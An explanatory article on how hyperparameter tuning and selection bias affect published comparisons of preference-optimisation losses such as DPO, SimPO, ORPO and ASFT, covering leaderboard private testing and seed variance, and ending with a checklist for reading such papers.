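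Tuning β made a large difference. Compared with β = 1 at its best learning rate, tuning raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model by 3.5 points with ORPO and 8.3 points with ASFT. On a summarisation task with a smaller model, ASFT gained 43.4 points.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent. The SFT model scored 10.27. The number of configurations follows from the search grids in the paper.

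| Method | Type of loss | Configurations | Best | Average of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 28.18 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 27.65 | 26.99 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 26.82 | 26.16 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 23.21 | 22.51 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 23.19 | 22.75 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 23.15 | 22.52 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 20.82 | 20.26 |

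Without the tuned β, ORPO would have scored about 24.8 and come fourth instead of first. ASFT would have scored about 12.6, little better than the SFT model. A paper that tested either method in its original form would have reached a very different conclusion about it.

The four pairwise methods are too close to rank. Their best scores span 1.4 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.8. Gorbatovski and colleagues also chose each method's settings using the same benchmarks they report, which adds some selection bias. If the settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 24 would score about 1.6 points too high and the best of 7 about 1.1. The difference in the number of settings tried could by itself produce roughly the 0.6-point lead that ORPO has over SimPO.

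The top-three averages are still biased upward, but a single lucky run affects them less. ORPO drops from first place to fourth on this measure because its best run was far ahead of its next two.

The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is much harder to explain by selection. It averages 5.1 points, and even the weakest pairwise method is 3.6 points ahead of the strongest pointwise one. The pointwise methods also had more configurations to select from, 112 in total compared with 67 for the pairwise methods. The gap remains in the top-three averages.

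Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the gap by considering all 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The actual division gave the largest difference on each of their four chat measures, for a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest the test can give. The four measures score the same eight sets of models, so their results are not independent.

NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all did best at 3 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest learning rate in the search grid. They might have done better at lower rates, which would narrow the gap. The Mistral 7B results make it less likely that this explains the whole gap. With that model, the best rates for NCA and ASFT were inside the grid and all four pairwise methods did best at its lower edge, yet every pairwise method still beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

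The pattern also appeared on mathematics problems, which can be scored without a judge. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the pairwise methods averaged 31.5% to 32.8% accuracy over six benchmarks, and the pointwise methods averaged 30.8% to 31.0%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the two ranges overlapped.

The choice of loss mattered less on easier or harder tasks. The best AlpacaEval 2 scores were all between 10.3% and 11.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same chat data as the 8-billion-parameter one. When the smaller model learned to summarise forum posts, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87.2%.

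The proposed explanation is that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to fit the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which is irrelevant to the ranking. Adding the same amount to the scores of both responses changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise loss, which depends only on the difference. A large model on an easy task has capacity to spare for this, and a small model on a hard task does badly with either kind of loss. An experiment with very small networks and artificial data showed the same pattern, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove that it holds for language models.

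### Why two careful comparisons disagree

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that many of the advantages claimed for newer methods disappear after tuning. SimPO is a good test of this because Meng and colleagues also tuned their baselines, and warned that earlier papers may not have done so. In their experiments with Llama 3 8B, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues later compared the two methods using Llama 3.1 8B and the same two training datasets, and found a lead of 0.8 points.

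The range of β searched may account for some of the difference. Meng and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO. The best values in the later search were 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B, both below that range. DPO might have done better in the SimPO paper with a smaller β. The starting models and other details also differed, so only a rerun with the wider range could settle whether it would have.

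The number of configurations is probably less important. A full grid over the ranges in the SimPO paper has 48 configurations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. If the final choice used AlpacaEval 2 scores with a standard error of 0.8 points, the extra candidates would add at most about half a point of selection bias to SimPO's lead. Even with 64 possible configurations, SLiC-HF, a version of SLiC with a supervised term, scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of the paper's set-ups.

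A third result instead favours DPO. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with both DPO and SimPO. SimPO averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for DPO, and scored 28.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1%. They tuned SimPO by searching over four learning rates, two dataset sizes and four combinations of β and γ. However, DPO was the main method in their paper, and SimPO was a side experiment.

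These results don't support a general ranking of DPO and SimPO. A developer with a new model and dataset should tune both, or choose one for practical reasons such as memory use.

### Where the papers selected and where they reported

The SimPO paper gives the search ranges for every method, the selected SimPO settings and the uncertainty in the benchmark scores. Its appendix on tuning does not name the data used to choose the settings. To help the baselines, Meng and colleagues searched learning rates separately for each method and started ORPO from the SFT model because that worked better than its original one-stage form. For one set-up, they also chose the sampling temperature using DPO and applied it to every method, which if anything favours DPO.

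Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, paired with worse responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Their model averaged 63.4 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 DPO model, whose training data came from much larger models. Tülu 3's developers had also used these benchmarks to guide its development, which gave the official model a further advantage.

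Selection bias of a few tenths of a point could reverse the order of 63.4 and 63.0. It would barely affect the paper's actual claim that the cheap data matches the expensive data, or the 6.2-point gain over the SFT model.

Geng and colleagues do select on the reported scores in one analysis. They built 21 datasets by pairing models of seven sizes, grouped the datasets by the model that wrote the chosen responses, and plotted the best result in each group. The 72-billion-parameter model's group had six datasets, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's had only one. Taking the best of more results should make the larger models look better. But performance levelled off once the chosen responses were about as good as the model being trained. The uneven group sizes should make this levelling off harder to see, so they don't explain it.

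They also repeated the main comparison from a different starting model, where training on the cheap data gave an average of 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original data. They report that their best model averaged lower than the official Tülu 3 model across six safety benchmarks (85.5 compared with 87.3).

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) is the clearest case of selecting settings and reporting results on the same tasks. The benchmark, tau2-bench, has 375 customer-service tasks in which a model talks to a simulated user and calls software tools. Tang first added a system that guides the choice of tools, which raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338. DPO on 161 preference pairs from the model's own attempts then raised it to 0.355. Tang scored 16 DPO configurations on all 375 tasks and used the one with the highest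 reward.

A rough calculation gives reason for caution about the DPO gain of 0.017. If half the variance in a task's result comes from luck within the task, the standard error is about 0.010 for an average over three rounds and about 0.014 for the difference between two such averages. The best of just five equally good configurations would also score about 0.012 too high by chance. Several of the 16 configurations were clearly worse than the rest, so fewer than 16 could have come first by luck.

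The preference pairs also came from the same tasks, so even a single configuration would have had an advantage. Tang acknowledges that the results show improvement within the benchmark, not on new tasks, and that error bars can't be computed from a single baseline run. Showing that the method works on new tasks would require building the pairs and choosing the settings on one set of tasks, then reporting results on another.

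### Private tests before a public score

Public leaderboards have the same problem when a company can test many models privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that a few companies had done this, including Meta, which tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The study argued that this gave those companies an unfair advantage.

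LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed this. It said that any company could submit models for testing, and that it published a score only for the model a company released, so nobody could simply report the highest score from private tests. It also criticised the study's simulation for treating variants as equally good when some are better than others.

Among 27 equally good variants whose ratings each have a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. This selection bias is smaller if the variants differ in quality. It disappears if the public rating comes from votes cast after the company made its choice, just as it does with a fresh test split.

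Fresh votes don't equalise tuning budgets, though. A company that tests 27 variants has a better chance of finding one that Arena's voters like than a company that tests one. Its higher rating is accurate, but it partly reflects the number of attempts, and a variant chosen to please those voters may have no advantage for other users. Publishing the number of private tests next to each rating would let readers take this into account.

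### Seeds and small benchmarks

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy on small mathematics benchmarks could have a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points between evaluation seeds for the same model. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. When they re-evaluated published reasoning models under the same conditions, many of the gains reported for reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared, while those from supervised fine-tuning held up better.

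Repeated sampling helps with part of this problem. Gorbatovski and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each AIME mathematics question and averaged over four seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds was below one point. But all the answers were to the same few questions, and a different set of questions might favour another method.

Varying the evaluation seed also doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. To learn whether a loss is better, rather than just one model trained with it, researchers have to train each method several times and report the mean and spread. Reporting the best of five training seeds for a new method and a single run for the baseline gives the new method an advantage of about 1.2 standard deviations of the variation between seeds.

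### A checklist for readers

These questions cover most of what can go wrong in a published comparison. If the answer to one of them isn't in the paper, it is sometimes in the code or configuration files.

- Which data decided the settings, and which data produced the reported scores? If they are the same, the scores are validation scores.
- Who chose the checkpoint, by what measure and on which data?
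- How many candidates did each method have, counting checkpoints and seeds as well as configurations?
- Did the researchers tune the baseline over a sensible range? A best value at the edge of the range suggests that they stopped too early.
- How many training seeds does each result cover, and is the reported figure their mean or their maximum?
- Do the intervals include variation between training runs, or only the sample of prompts? Is the lead large compared with the uncertainty in the difference?
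- Does the result hold for a second model, dataset or judge that played no part in the tuning?
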